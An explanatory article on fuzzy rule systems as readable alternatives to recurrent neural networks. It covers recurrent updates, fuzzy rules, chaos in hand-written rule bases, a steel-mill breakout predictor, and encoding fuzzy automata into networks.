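# Fuzzy rule systems as transparent alternatives to recurrent neural networks

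## Why recurrent networks are hard to read, and what a fuzzy rule is

A recurrent neural network processes a sequence, such as the words of a sentence or the hourly readings of a gauge, one element at a time. At each step, its units receive the new element and their own outputs from the previous step. The list of those outputs is called the hidden state, and a recurrent unit is one component of that list together with the computation that updates it. The hidden state is the network's only memory, so the first word of a film review can affect the network's final verdict only by passing information through every hidden state in between.

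A fuzzy rule is an if-then statement whose conditions can be true to a degree. "If the water level is high and the rain is heavy, then the next level is 1.0" is a fuzzy rule, provided someone has defined the degree to which a given level counts as high. People can write such rules by hand and debate them one by one, which they can't realistically do with a table of trained weights. Since the 1990s, researchers have tried to combine fuzzy rules with recurrent networks. Some build rule systems that have a memory because they use their own past output as a condition. Others translate a trained recurrent network into rules. Both groups hope for a memory made up of statements that a person can understand and check.

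### The recurrent update

The simplest recurrent network computes

h(t) = s(W h(t−1) + U x(t) + b)

Here x(t) is the input at step t, a list of numbers, and h(t) is the hidden state. W and U are tables of weights, and b is a list of constants called biases. The logistic function s(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) acts on each component separately and maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Each unit takes a weighted sum of all the previous outputs and all the current inputs, adds its bias and applies s to the result. A layer of 600 units with 600 inputs has 600 × 1,201 = 720,600 adjustable numbers. Training adjusts them until the outputs fit the examples, but does nothing to make individual units meaningful.

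Many networks use tanh, whose output lies between −1 and 1, instead of the logistic function. The logistic function suits fuzzy rules better because its output lies between 0 and 1 and can be read as a degree of truth. An exact translation of single neurons into rules relies on this reading.

Long short-term memory networks (LSTMs) add a separate memory cell and three gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that the network recomputes at each step. The gates set how much of the cell to keep, how much new content to write to it, and how much to release into the hidden state. Gated recurrent units (GRUs) have two gates. One sets how much of the old state is used to compute a candidate for the new state, and the other sets how the old state and the candidate are blended.

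LSTMs and GRUs were once the standard models for text but no longer are. One main reason, according to *ParaRNN* (Danieli, Rodríguez and colleagues, 2025), is that a classical recurrent network must process its training text step by step, while a transformer, the design behind most current language models, processes all positions in parallel. A transformer does this through attention, which lets each position draw directly on earlier ones.

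Recurrence has since returned in an altered form. In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters in which three recurrent layers alternate with one attention layer, and compared it with an otherwise nearly identical transformer. The hybrid matched the transformer's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, with 49% fewer training tokens (word pieces). On RULER, a test of long texts, the hybrid scored 76.9 and the transformer 70.9 at 64,000 tokens when both used the same method to extend the length of text they could process, though a few details of the later training stages also differed. Hybrids keep some attention layers because the recurrent layers have a fixed-size memory, which makes copying and recall difficult. Hybrids are also now widely used outside research. *Accelerating Long-Context Decoding in Large-Scale Hybrid LLMs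 Without Retraining* (2026) lists Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K3 among the models in which only a minority of layers use full attention.

Unlike the formula above, the recurrent layers in *Olmo Hybrid* have an update that is linear in the state, with no squashing function around it, which makes them easy to train in parallel. Nonlinear recurrence may have a future too. Danieli and colleagues found a way to train it in parallel, though they had to simplify how the units feed into one another. Their adapted LSTM and GRU models, also at 7 billion parameters, predicted text about as well as transformers of similar size.

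### Why single units resist names

Recurrent networks are hard to read because a unit's response to an input also depends on its own previous output and on the other units that feed into it, which makes it hard to describe the unit's job with a short label. For example, suppose a sigmoid unit A has weight 4 on its own previous output, weight 1 on an input x, and bias −3. When x = 1 and A's previous output was 0.1, the weighted sum is 0.4 + 1 − 3 = −1.6, so the output rises to about 0.17. If the previous output was 0.9, the sum is 1.6 and the output falls to about 0.83. The label "rises when x arrives" is therefore wrong for A even when no other unit feeds into it. If a unit B with previous output close to 1 also feeds into A with weight 3, the same input takes A from 0.1 to about 0.80. A correct label for A would then have to include B, whose own label would have to include whatever feeds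 into B.

Feedback makes this worse with every step. The state h(t−1) is itself a squashed mixture of x(t−1) and h(t−2), so one step further on the network computes

h(t) = s(W s(W h(t−2) + U x(t−1) + b) + U x(t) + b)

and the expression keeps nesting for as long as the sequence runs. A unit's value at step 50 blends the current input with traces of 49 earlier ones, and the same weights W both preserve old information and transform it. Fan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *On Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks*, list this recursion as a source of opacity in its own right, because even a simple rule, applied to its own output again and again, can behave chaotically. That is a warning about what can happen. Plenty of trained recurrent networks behave quite tamely.

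The best-known observation of how recurrent networks scatter information over units comes from *Understanding Hidden Memories of Recurrent Neural Networks* (2017), in which Ming, Cao and colleagues built a visual tool for inspecting networks trained on text. They measured how much the hidden state changes when the network reads a given word, and averaged this over all occurrences of the word because its effect depends on the preceding text. They reported that a word generally changes almost every unit, and that a single unit may respond strongly to a whole set of words. They gave no figure for "almost every", so this is a qualitative observation from their experiments.

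Plots by Ming and colleagues show that the scatter still has structure. In an LSTM with 600 memory cells per layer, "he" and "she" produced similar patterns of change across the cells, while "for" produced a very different one. The network had separated pronouns from prepositions through the pattern across cells. In response, Ming and colleagues gave up on labelling individual units and sorted units and words into matching clusters.

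Some units have a function that people can identify. Karpathy, Johnson and Fei-Fei (2015), in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks*, trained LSTMs to predict the next character in *War and Peace* and in the source code of the Linux kernel. One memory cell started high on each new line and decayed towards its end, like a counter. Another switched on inside quotation marks and kept track of a quotation for about 230 characters, although training passed error signals back over only 100. These examples are hand-picked. Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Reverse engineering recurrent networks for sentiment classification reveals line attractor dynamics*, note that most units have no clear interpretation. They also cite earlier work in which units with readable behaviour mattered no more to performance than the rest, so studying the readable ones may give a wrong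 idea of how the network works.

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) offers an explanation for why single units in ordinary feedforward layers can be readable. A nonlinear function that acts on each unit separately makes the units special directions in the space of possible activity. The logistic function in the recurrent update acts in the same way, so the explanation plausibly carries over. This makes readable units possible but doesn't make them likely. Suppose that a network stores the water level as the difference between two units and the recent rainfall as their sum. A simple calculation recovers either quantity, yet each unit on its own carries some of both. *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) makes the general point that studying single neurons will reveal little where the information lies in directions that combine several neurons.

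The argument for reading single entries of the state is, if anything, weaker for the linear layers of current hybrids, because the update that Merrill and colleagues use doesn't apply a squashing function to each entry separately. The size of the state also makes single entries harder to read, since one such layer in their model has a state of about 550,000 numbers.

Recurrent networks can sometimes be read. Maheswaranathan and colleagues trained four types of recurrent network to tell positive reviews from negative ones, using three collections of reviews, and examined the whole hidden state at once. In their main example, an LSTM trained on Yelp reviews, two or three directions in the state space accounted for about 90% of the variation in the state. Along these directions, the state moved nearly in a line. Words like "amazing" pushed it one way, words like "horrible" pushed it the other,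 and neutral words left it roughly where it was. The state therefore worked as a running tally of praise and complaint, and the other types of network did much the same.

This analysis interprets the network well without having to label any individual unit. The task requires remembering basically one quantity, so the result is little evidence of how well the method would work on harder tasks. It is also mixed evidence for fuzzy rules. Simple statements about a recurrent network's memory can be true, but fuzzy rules try to turn each unit into a logical statement, and the evidence for simple statements is weakest for individual units.

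### Fuzzy sets, rules and firing strengths

Unlike a recurrent network, a fuzzy system starts with named categories, such as "high", and then defines them numerically. An ordinary set either contains a value or does not, but a fuzzy set contains it to a degree between 0 and 1, which is given by the set's membership function. The degree measures how well the word fits the value, not a probability, so saying that a level of 0.7 belongs to "high" to degree 0.7 expresses no doubt about the level itself.

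The sets usually carry everyday labels. *Alternating Bi-Objective Optimization for Explainable Neuro-Fuzzy Systems* (Khaled, Kaymak and Genga, 2026) gives "low", "medium" and "high" as typical labels, and describes the common bell-shaped membership function exp(−(x − c)²/(2d²)), with centre c and width d. If "high" has centre 1 and width 0.5, a level of 0.5 is high to degree 0.61. Straight-line membership functions work just as well for small examples.

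A fuzzy rule joins several such conditions with "and". Its firing strength is the degree to which all its conditions hold for a given input, usually calculated by multiplying the membership degrees. If the level is high to degree 0.4 and the rain is heavy to degree 0.8, a rule that requires both has a firing strength of 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.32. A system's rule base consists of all its rules and the way it combines their outputs.

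Fuzzy rules differ in what follows the "then". A Mamdani rule concludes with another fuzzy set, as in "if the level is high and the rain is heavy, then the next level is high". The system merges the conclusions of all its rules into one fuzzy set over the possible next levels, then defuzzifies that set, which means turning it into a number, for instance by taking its centre of gravity. A Takagi-Sugeno-Kang (TSK) rule concludes with a number or a formula in the inputs, so it needs no defuzzification. Wu, Lin and colleagues (2019), in *On the Functional Equivalence of TSK Fuzzy Systems to Neural Networks*, say that TSK systems are much more popular in practice than Mamdani systems because they are simple and flexible.

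The output of a TSK system is a weighted average. If rule k fires at strength f_k and concludes y_k, the system returns

y = (f_1 y_1 + … + f_K y_K) / (f_1 + … + f_K)

so that each rule pulls the result towards its own conclusion in proportion to how well its conditions fit.

### A rule base with a memory

A rule base becomes a recurrent fuzzy system when some of its inputs are its own earlier outputs or firing strengths. For example, let a water tank's level L and the rain r both lie between 0 and 1. The level is high to degree L and low to degree 1 − L, and the rain is heavy to degree r and light to degree 1 − r. Four TSK rules give the next level, which becomes L in the following step. The table shows two steps, starting from L = 0.4 with the rain held at 0.8.

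| If the level is … and the rain is … | then the next level is | Firing strength, step 1 | Firing strength, step 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| high, heavy | 1.0 | 0.32 | 0.486 |
| high, light | 0.6 | 0.08 | 0.122 |
| low, heavy | 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.314 |
| low, light | 0 | 0.12 | 0.078 |

The firing strengths add up to 1 at each step, so the weighted average needs no division. The first step gives 0.32 × 1.0 + 0.08 × 0.6 + 0.48 × 0.5 + 0.12 × 0 = 0.608. With 0.608 as the new level and the same rain, the second step gives about 0.716. The rule for a low level in heavy rain fires most strongly at first, but the rule for a high level in heavy rain overtakes it as the tank fills.

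This system has the same skeleton as a recurrent network: a state, an input, and a fixed function that turns both into the next state. Multiplied out, the four rules amount to

next L = 0.6 L + 0.5 r − 0.1 L r

which mixes old and new information just as a recurrent unit does. The effect of rain even depends on the level, through the last term, and after ten steps L contains traces of ten amounts of rain. Yet L keeps its name throughout, because a person decided at the outset that it stands for the level and wrote every rule accordingly. Fuzzy rules do not remove the mixing. They start from a state variable that already means something, which is exactly what a trained hidden unit usually lacks.

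The multiplied-out formula also shows a limit of reading the rules one at a time. With the rain fixed at 0.8, it becomes next L = 0.52 L + 0.4, and applying it repeatedly moves the level towards 0.4/0.48, or about 0.833, from any starting point. That value appears in none of the four rules, so even a person who understood each rule perfectly would have to do some algebra or run the system to learn where the level settles.

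The tank example also has very few rules. Wu and colleagues point out that a rule base covering every combination of p fuzzy sets for each of d inputs needs p^d rules. With two sets per input, two inputs need 4 rules, but twenty inputs need 1,048,576. They add that a rule base becomes harder to understand when each input activates too many rules, and the tank example already activates all four. Khaled and colleagues warn that TSK systems can become as opaque as any black box if engineers tune them only for accuracy. They regard Mamdani rules as easier to read and TSK rules as more precise.

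### Readable and faithful are different things

Rules are transparent when they are both readable and faithful. Readability is how well a person can understand the rules and predict from them what the system will do. Faithfulness is how closely the rules match what a network computes, over a stated set of inputs and sequence lengths. Either property is easy to achieve without the other. A set of four rules may be easy to read but have little to do with the network it is meant to explain, and a full list of the network's weights matches the network exactly but doesn't help a person understand it.

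Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often conflate such properties and that this is dangerous. Their own contrast is between faithfulness and plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. In their example, a judge sees a model's prediction about a defendant with a convincing explanation that does not reflect how the model made the prediction, and takes the explanation at face value. They also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, since any simplified account of a model will differ from the model on some inputs.

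Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" to mean accuracy about a model's true reasoning process, which requires more than matching its outputs. Two systems can reach the same answers in different ways, but according to Jacovi and Goldberg, many evaluations rest on the unstated assumption that the same answers imply the same reasoning. With a recurrent network, one can at least require the rules to reproduce the hidden state at every step as well.

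Sequence length belongs in the definition because feedback carries errors forward. Suppose a network computes the tank's level exactly as the table prescribes, and a description of it uses the same rules except that it gives 0.4 instead of 0.5 for a low level in heavy rain. Starting from L = 0.4 and r = 0.8, the description is off by 0.048 after one step. The error after the second step is 0.060 if the description continues from its own output, but only 0.031 if it is reset to the network's level before that step. A test of faithfulness therefore has to specify which of these two ways the description is run.

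In that example the rules describe a separate system. A rule base can also be the model itself, as with the original tank rules, where the four lines are the whole computation and there is no network to be faithful to. Even so, Jacovi and Goldberg warn against accepting without checking that a model is readable by design, and the words in fuzzy rules can mislead. If training moves the centre of "high" down to 0.3, the rules still compute exactly what the system does, but a person who takes "high" in its ordinary sense will predict the wrong thing.

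Rules that describe a network are separate from the network and may not match its behaviour. *DeepSeer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) shows this kind of separate description outside fuzzy logic. It groups similar hidden states of a recurrent network into a finite-state machine, a diagram of a limited number of states and the transitions between them, which is far smaller than the network. In a study with 28 programmers, those who used the diagrams understood the network's behaviour better and found the causes of its mistakes more accurately than those who used LIME, a popular explanation tool.

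This is good evidence that the diagrams are useful, but weaker evidence that they are faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg explain why with an invented tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would learn when to trust the model and would do better at their task, even though the highlighting would reveal nothing about how the model works.

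## Hand-written fuzzy rules with feedback

In the simplest recurrent fuzzy systems, an expert writes the rules by hand. Engineers have built such systems since the mid-1990s. Adamy and Kempf (2003) formally defined them in *Regularity and chaos in recurrent fuzzy systems* and asked how much of their behaviour a person can work out from the rules alone.

### From words to numbers and back

In Adamy and Kempf's definition, each state variable and each input has a list of words, such as "small", "moderate" and "large". For every combination of words, the expert writes exactly one rule, whose conclusion gives the next state. The conclusion must use words already listed for the state, so that the output of one step can serve as a condition in the next. The water tank in the previous section would not meet this definition, because two of its rules have the conclusions 0.5 and 0.6, which have no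 corresponding words.

Each word has a fuzzy set whose membership peaks at a value called the core position. Membership may only rise on the way to the core position and only fall beyond it, and every possible value must belong to some set. Most importantly, at the core position of one word, the membership of every other word must be zero. The system also uses the core positions as its outputs, so a rule that concludes "large" returns the core position of "large". Although the rules have words on both sides, they are in effect TSK rules with fixed numbers as conclusions. If a step returns exactly the core position of "large", the next step treats it as large and nothing else, so the word is preserved even though it is passed on as a number.

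Adamy and Kempf's running example is an insect population with one generation a year. The state is the population size and the input is the food supply. On a logarithmic scale, the core positions of a small, moderate and large population are 5, 6 and 7, which correspond to 100,000, one million and ten million insects. If food is scarce, the next population is small. If food is plentiful, a small population becomes moderate, a moderate one becomes large, and a large one eats so much that it falls back to moderate.

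If the sets are triangular, membership falls in a straight line from 1 at a word's core position to 0 at the next word's. The three rules for a large food supply then amount to "next x = x + 1" below 6 and "next x = 13 − x" above it. If x starts at 5.2, it goes to 6.2, then 6.8, then back to 6.2, and the population keeps alternating between about 1.6 and 6.3 million insects.

### The state graph

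The state graph has a node for each word and an arrow for each rule, labelled with the input that triggers the rule. With a large food supply, one arrow runs from small to moderate, and two more connect moderate and large, one in each direction. The result is a finite automaton, also called a finite-state machine.

The graph is exact at the core positions. Adamy and Kempf prove that a system whose state and inputs are all at core positions follows the automaton step for step, however many state variables it has. This holds because only one rule fires, and its output is again a core position.

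Between core positions, several rules fire at once and the system averages their conclusions, so whether the graph is accurate there needs a further argument. Adamy and Kempf call a system with one state variable automaton-like if the graph is never far off over a single step. This means that for any current state and input, at least one combination of the core positions on either side of them must lead, by its rule, to a core position next to the true next state.

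A person can check this by reading the rules. If one condition of a rule changes to a neighbouring word, the conclusion must stay the same or move to a neighbouring word. Adamy and Kempf call this property rule-continuity. They prove that a rule-continuous system with one state variable is automaton-like, and that if the membership functions are continuous, no system without rule-continuity is automaton-like throughout.

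The insect rules pass, and the simulated population alternates as the graph suggests. But the guarantee is loose enough that, under the same rules, a population of exactly 6.5 stays at 6.5 forever, even though the graph for a large food supply has no node where the population stays constant. The definition allows this because 6 and 7 lead to each other and both are neighbours of 6.5.

When the sets are triangular and evenly spaced, rule-continuity gives a stronger guarantee. As the state moves from one core position to the next, the conclusion moves by at most the same distance, so two states under the same input can't drift further apart. *Equilibria of recurrent fuzzy systems* (2003) proves that systems with this property have a resting state for every constant input, that a state which starts near a resting state stays near it, and that chaos cannot occur. Small errors in the starting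 value therefore don't grow, even if the system runs on its own output for a thousand steps.

### A rule base in a steel mill

*Breakout Prediction for Continuous Casting by Fuzzy Mealy Automata* (Adamy, 1995) describes an industrial system of this kind, developed at Siemens. In continuous casting, molten steel passes through a cooled mould and leaves it as a strand with a solid shell and a liquid core. Sometimes the shell sticks to the mould and tears, and liquid steel can then break out below the mould and severely damage the plant. Sensors in the mould wall register such a "sticker" as a rise in temperature followed by a drop below the normal level.

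A single reading isn't enough to identify that shape, so the system's memory holds one number per sensor that measures how far a dangerous pattern has developed. Adamy calls this number a breakout probability but notes that he doesn't mean this in the statistical sense. The rules combine the number with the current temperature and its latest change.

The patent, *Device for early detection of break-outs during continuous casting* (1997), gives sample values for the state. An initial rise in temperature moves it from 0 to 0.1. A steeper climb takes it to 0.4, the peak to 0.7, the fall to 0.9, and the drop below normal to 1.0. Each increase requires the previous stage, so a high temperature alone does not raise the state. A small departure from the pattern leaves the state unchanged or lowers it by one word, and a large one resets it to zero. Further rules compare neighbouring sensors. After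 an alarm, the operator or an automatic control slows the casting until the shell has healed.

This memory is very easy to read, because an operator who sees 0.7 knows which part of the pattern has already occurred. The patent contrasts this with neural networks, whose criteria the operator cannot see and whose training data cannot be reused unchanged at another plant.

There is less evidence that it works well. Adamy shows the system recognizing one sticker and gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or comparison with a network. Siemens' *SIROLL cis BOPS Breakout Prediction System For a Higher Casting Productivity* (2004), a sales brochure, lists mills in Germany, India and South Africa that use the system. The list is decent evidence that plants found the system usable, but it doesn't show how often the system misses stickers or raises false alarms.

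Because of the resets, the rules also skip words. A high state can only rise, stay, drop by one word or fall to zero, so somewhere two neighbouring rules must have conclusions several words apart. Suppose the state is 0.9 and the readings fall midway between a rule that keeps it there and a rule that resets it. The average is 0.45, which is neither rule's conclusion and is close to the 0.4 that normally stands for a temperature still rising. A changing temperature may well correct the error at the next step, but the theorem about automaton-like behaviour does not cover this rule base.

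### Three rules that produce chaos

Skipped words can do much more damage than this. Take a state with three words, no input, and these rules:

- If the state is low, the next state is low.
- If the state is medium, the next state is high.
- If the state is high, the next state is low.

Let the sets be triangular, with cores at 0, 0.5 and 1. A state of 0.21 is low to degree 0.58 and medium to degree 0.42, so the next state is 0.58 × 0 + 0.42 × 1 = 0.42. In general, for a state x, the next state is 2x when x is below 0.5 and 2 − 2x when it is above. This function is called the tent map, after the shape of its graph. The table shows how the state changes over time from two nearby starting values.

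| Step | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.32 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.56 |
| Second run | 0.22 | 0.44 | 0.88 | 0.24 | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.08 |
| Gap | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.24 | 0.48 |

The gap between the two runs doubles whenever both states lie on the same side of 0.5. Both runs start slightly more low than medium, but after six steps the first is medium to degree 0.88 and the second is low to degree 0.84. An error of 0.001 in the starting value can grow to half the range in nine steps.

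In the state graph, medium leads to high, high leads to low, and low leads to low forever, so the system looks harmless. The graph is exactly right for starts at 0, 0.5 and 1, but a start at 0.49 goes to 0.98 and 0.04, then climbs through 0.08, 0.16 and 0.32 to 0.64. The rule "low leads to low" holds at 0, but every state just above 0 moves away from 0.

In exact arithmetic, a run of the tent map from 0.21 ends up in a loop of ten values and never reaches 0. A simulation can even seem to confirm the graph, because ordinary computers store each number in a limited number of binary digits and each step uses one up. The simulated run reaches exactly 0 in under sixty steps and stays there.

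A person can understand every rule, calculate any single step by hand, and still be unable to predict where the system will be in twenty steps. Grim (1993), in *Self-Reference and Chaos in Fuzzy Logic*, had found the same in an even simpler setting, where sentences that refer to their own degree of truth can behave chaotically.

The graph can also mislead when the system isn't chaotic. If the third rule becomes "if the state is high, the next state is high", the graph still shows low leading to low. But a start at 0.1 goes to 0.2, 0.4, 0.8 and then 1, where it stays, and every other start above 0 also ends at 1. Someone reading the rules would probably predict the wrong outcome for most low starts.

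### Finding chaos in the rules

A person can detect the tent map's chaos from the same three rules, which is the best reply to that example. Adamy and Kempf use the mathematician Robert Devaney's standard definition, under which a system is chaotic if, on some set of states, runs from any small region reach every other region, repeating runs pass arbitrarily close to every state, and runs that start close together move apart.

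Adamy and Kempf first produce chaos in the insect model by changing one rule. Under the new rule, if food is plentiful and the population is large, competition is so fierce that the next population is small. The graph then has a three-step loop from small to moderate to large and back to small. A 1975 theorem by Li and Yorke implies that a continuous function on an interval is chaotic if it has a cycle of length three. In the simulation, two populations of about 200,000 that differed by fewer than 300 insects soon diverged. They came close again after 40 years and then diverged once more.

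Adamy and Kempf turn this and related theorems into checks on the state graph. The checks apply to systems with one state variable and continuous membership functions. Hold the input at one word and follow the arrows. The system is chaotic, for that input and for inputs close enough to it, if the graph contains any of the following:

- a loop whose length is not 1, 2, 4, 8 or another power of two;
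- a loop with two successive steps up, or two successive steps down;
- a path that starts with two steps up and later comes back to its first word or below, or the mirror image of such a path;
- a path that jumps over a word and doesn't turn back at the next step, while the word it jumped over leads to the path's first word or beyond.

The first three checks don't detect the tent rules, because the rules' only loop is low to low, which has length 1, and no path takes two steps in the same direction. The fourth check does detect them, because high jumps over medium to low and stays there, while medium leads to high. The pattern works because the rules stretch the lower half of the range over the whole range and do the same with the upper half in reverse. Repeated stretching and folding separates neighbouring values while keeping them within the range.

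If a higher state never leads to a lower next state, whatever the input, the system cannot be chaotic. The same holds if a higher state never leads to a higher next state.

These checks are useful but incomplete. Adamy and Kempf give an example with two input words in which neither word produces chaos, but a mixture of 75% of one and 25% of the other does. Mixing can also remove chaos. The tent rules and their mirror image (low to high, medium to low, high to high) are equally chaotic, but when they are mixed in equal parts, the next state is always 0.5.

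A positive result can also mislead in practice, because the chaotic set may be tiny. For example, with four evenly spaced words, the rules could send very low to low, low to very high, high to very high, and very high to very low. The loop of three guarantees chaos. But almost every starting state eventually lands between low and high. From there it goes straight to very high and then follows the loop exactly, so the plain state graph is a better guide here than the theorem.

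The restriction to one state variable matters most for a comparison with recurrent networks. With two variables, a rotation by 120 degrees has cycles of length three but no chaos, so the first check fails. The state graph also grows as fast with the number of variables as a full rule base does. An ordinary recurrent network has no ready-made state graph, and diagrams like DeepSeer's depend on grouping the hidden states that the network happens to visit. Hand-written rules therefore have a real advantage for a memory of one named quantity, but it is much less clear that this advantage holds for memories as large as those in recurrent networks.

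In *Stabilization of Recurrent Fuzzy Systems via Sum of Squares-based Hybrid Control*, Gering and Adamy (2014) acknowledge a trade-off in a later version of these systems, whose rules give rates of change. The rules are easy to interpret but only approximate, since they leave out what happens between core positions, while the exact formulas are not interpretable. They therefore add controllers that force the system to pass from one region of states to the next in a fixed order, so that a finite automaton describes those transitions correctly. In its strict form, the method suits only a narrow class of systems because it more or less requires the controller to steer each state variable independently.

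## A fuzzy automaton built into a recurrent network

In *Equivalence in Knowledge Representation*, Giles, Omlin and Thornber (1999) tried to combine the readable memory of rules written by an expert with a neural network. They started from the states of a fuzzy automaton, worked out which weights would make a recurrent network move between those states, and set the weights directly, without training. They hoped that engineers could put such networks on chips for real-time control, or use the method to give a network some expert knowledge before training it.

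### An automaton in several states at once

Unlike the finite automata in the previous section, a fuzzy finite-state automaton can be in several states at once, each to a degree between 0 and 1. It reads a sequence of symbols from a fixed list. Each transition has a starting state, a symbol, a target state and a degree θ, and the same symbol can lead from one state to several targets.

For example, suppose that a monitor for a water pump gets one reading from a pressure gauge at each step, either "drop" or "steady". Its states are normal, leaking and blocked, and it has these transitions:

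| Current state | Next state after "drop" | Next state after "steady" |
|---|---|---|
| normal | leaking (0.8) and blocked (0.5) | normal (0.6) |
| leaking | leaking (0.8) | normal (0.6) |
| blocked | blocked (0.5) | blocked (0.5) |

The monitor starts in the normal state to degree 1. After one drop, it is in the leaking state to degree 0.8 and in the blocked state to degree 0.5. The degrees don't have to add up to 1 because the monitor is in both states at once, whereas a probabilistic automaton is always in exactly one state and moves to the next at random.

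In Giles and colleagues' version, the degree of an active state is the degree of the transition that just led to it. After a drop, a steady reading and another drop, the monitor is again in the leaking state to degree 0.8, even though the normal state in between had only degree 0.6. Other definitions keep more of the history. Omlin, Thornber and Giles (1996), in *Fuzzy Finite-state Automata Can Be Deterministically Encoded into Recurrent Neural Networks*, rate each path by its weakest transition and use the rating of the best path, which would give 0.6 here. Doostfatemeh and Kremer (2005), in *New directions in fuzzy automata*, use a general function of the old state's degree and the transition's degree, which leaves the choice of rule open.

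Under the 1999 definition, the automaton therefore carries forward only which states are active. The latest transition sets their degrees, which makes the automaton easier to analyse but less fuzzy than its name suggests.

### One recurrent unit per state

The construction has four steps:

1. Each state gets one recurrent unit, whose output should equal the degree of that state. Each symbol gets one input unit, which is 1 when the symbol arrives and 0 otherwise.
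2. The units connect through second-order weights. An ordinary weight multiplies the output of one unit. A second-order weight W_ijk multiplies the output of state unit j by the value of input unit k and sends the result to state unit i. The product works as an "and", just as it does in a rule's firing strength.
3. If state j leads to state i on symbol k, the weight W_ijk is +H, where H is one positive number for the whole network. If state j doesn't lead back to itself on symbol k, the weight W_jjk is −H, so that the unit switches itself off. All other second-order weights are zero.
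4. Each unit gets a ceiling θ, equal to the degree of the transition that leads to its state on the current symbol.

Now let x be the sum of the signals that reach a unit, counting each +H weight as +1 and each −H weight as −1. The unit's next output is

g(x) = θ / (1 + exp(H(θ − 2x) / (2θ)))

For θ = 1, this is the ordinary logistic function with a bias of −H/2. A smaller θ lowers the ceiling to θ and moves the midpoint, where the output is half its ceiling, to x = θ/2. With H = 10 and θ = 0.3, an input of x = 0.3 gives 0.3 / (1 + e^(−5)), or about 0.298, so the unit is nearly at its ceiling when its state should be active. When the state should be inactive, an input of x = 0 gives 0.3 / (1 + e^5), or about 0.002.

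A person can read this network's rules from its weights. The +H weight from "normal" to "leaking" for the symbol "drop", together with the ceiling of 0.8, amounts to the rule "if the pump is normal and the pressure drops, then it is leaking to degree 0.8". There are also few weights to read. Omlin and colleagues need at most 3mn second-order weights in the version for ordinary automata, where n is the number of states and m the number of symbols. With 100 states and two symbols, that is at most 600 of about 20,000 possible weights.

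The next table compares the pump monitor with its network, which receives its own outputs as input throughout. It lists only the active states because the other outputs are practically zero.

| Reading | Automaton | Network, H = 10 | Network, H = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| drop | leaking 0.8, blocked 0.5 | 0.800, 0.500 | 0.800, 0.500 |
| steady | normal 0.6, blocked 0.5 | 0.600, 0.497 | 0.600, 0.500 |
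| drop | leaking 0.8, blocked 0.5 | 0.739, 0.500 | 0.795, 0.500 |

The third step is the least accurate because the leaking unit needs to reach 0.8 but receives an input of only 0.6. Doubling H removes most of that error.

### When one state needs two degrees

The construction fails if two transitions on the same symbol lead to the same state with different degrees. Suppose an engineer treats a second drop in a row as stronger evidence of a leak and raises the degree of the transition from leaking to itself from 0.8 to 0.9. On a drop, the leaking unit would then need a ceiling of 0.8 if the pump was normal before and 0.9 if it was already leaking, but one unit can't have both. Giles and colleagues call this an ambiguity.

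An ambiguity is harmless if the two starting states are never active together and the network can select the right ceiling, but checking every path through the automaton would take a lot of computation. Giles and colleagues instead remove all ambiguities in advance by adding states. In the pump example, the transition with degree 0.9 would lead to a new state, "leaking 2", which has the same outgoing transitions as "leaking". Each unit then has a single ceiling for each symbol. They prove that the procedure works for every fuzzy automaton, always terminates, and leaves the set of degrees in use at each step unchanged.

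The drawback is a larger automaton, with eight states instead of four in the worked example. In tests on randomly generated automata, the final size seemed to grow in proportion to the original number of states and to the largest number of states that any one state could move to on a single symbol.

The procedure also makes the automaton harder to read, which Giles and colleagues don't discuss. "Leaking 2" happens to mean something like "leaking for at least two readings", but the procedure doesn't supply such meanings. A person now has to look at two units to know whether the pump is leaking. The order in which the procedure visits the states doesn't affect their final number, but it does affect the resulting automaton, so the exact role of some new states depends on an arbitrary choice. Eight states are still manageable, but the one-to-one match between units and concepts would be much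 less useful in an automaton with a hundred states, many of them copies.

### Why the states last

In the tent map from the previous section, a tiny error can grow until it ruins a prediction. Errors can also build up in this network, because its inactive units output small values like 0.002 instead of exactly 0, and other units receive these values as input. If the values add up, an inactive unit's output may rise a little at each step until the unit looks active.

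A single unit with θ = 0.3 that reads only its own previous output shows why this need not happen. With H = 10, an output that starts at 0 moves to 0.0020 and then settles at about 0.0022, while one that starts at 0.3 settles at about 0.2978. Both resting values are stable, so the unit returns to them after a small disturbance. A third resting value, at 0.15, is unstable, and any deviation from it grows.

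With H = 3, the two stable values disappear and 0.15 becomes the only resting value. Outputs that start at 0 and 0.3 both drift towards it, reaching about 0.144 and 0.156 after ten steps. H must be large because otherwise the difference between an active and an inactive state almost vanishes, as it does here.

The required size of H depends on how many units can send residues to the same unit. Giles and colleagues plot the case of H = 8 and a ceiling θ of 1. A unit that receives residues from one or two others still has a low resting value. With four or ten, it has none, so its output climbs even if its state was never active. The ceiling does not affect this analysis, because changing θ only rescales the input and output.

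Giles and colleagues extend this reasoning to the whole network. Their theorem sets conditions on H, on the largest number of transitions into any state, and on the smallest and largest degrees in the automaton. If these conditions hold, the units of active states stay high and all other units stay low for every sequence of symbols. The required H does not depend on the length of the sequence, so the network is equally reliable on long and short sequences. No test could give such a strong guarantee, and none of the recurrent networks discussed so far has one.

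The guarantee can fail when the degrees are too spread out, because a unit switches on only if its input exceeds half its ceiling. If the steady reading made the pump normal to degree 0.3 instead of 0.6, the next drop would bring the leaking unit to only about 0.18, although it should reach 0.8. A larger H increases the error, and with H = 20 the unit would reach only about 0.06.

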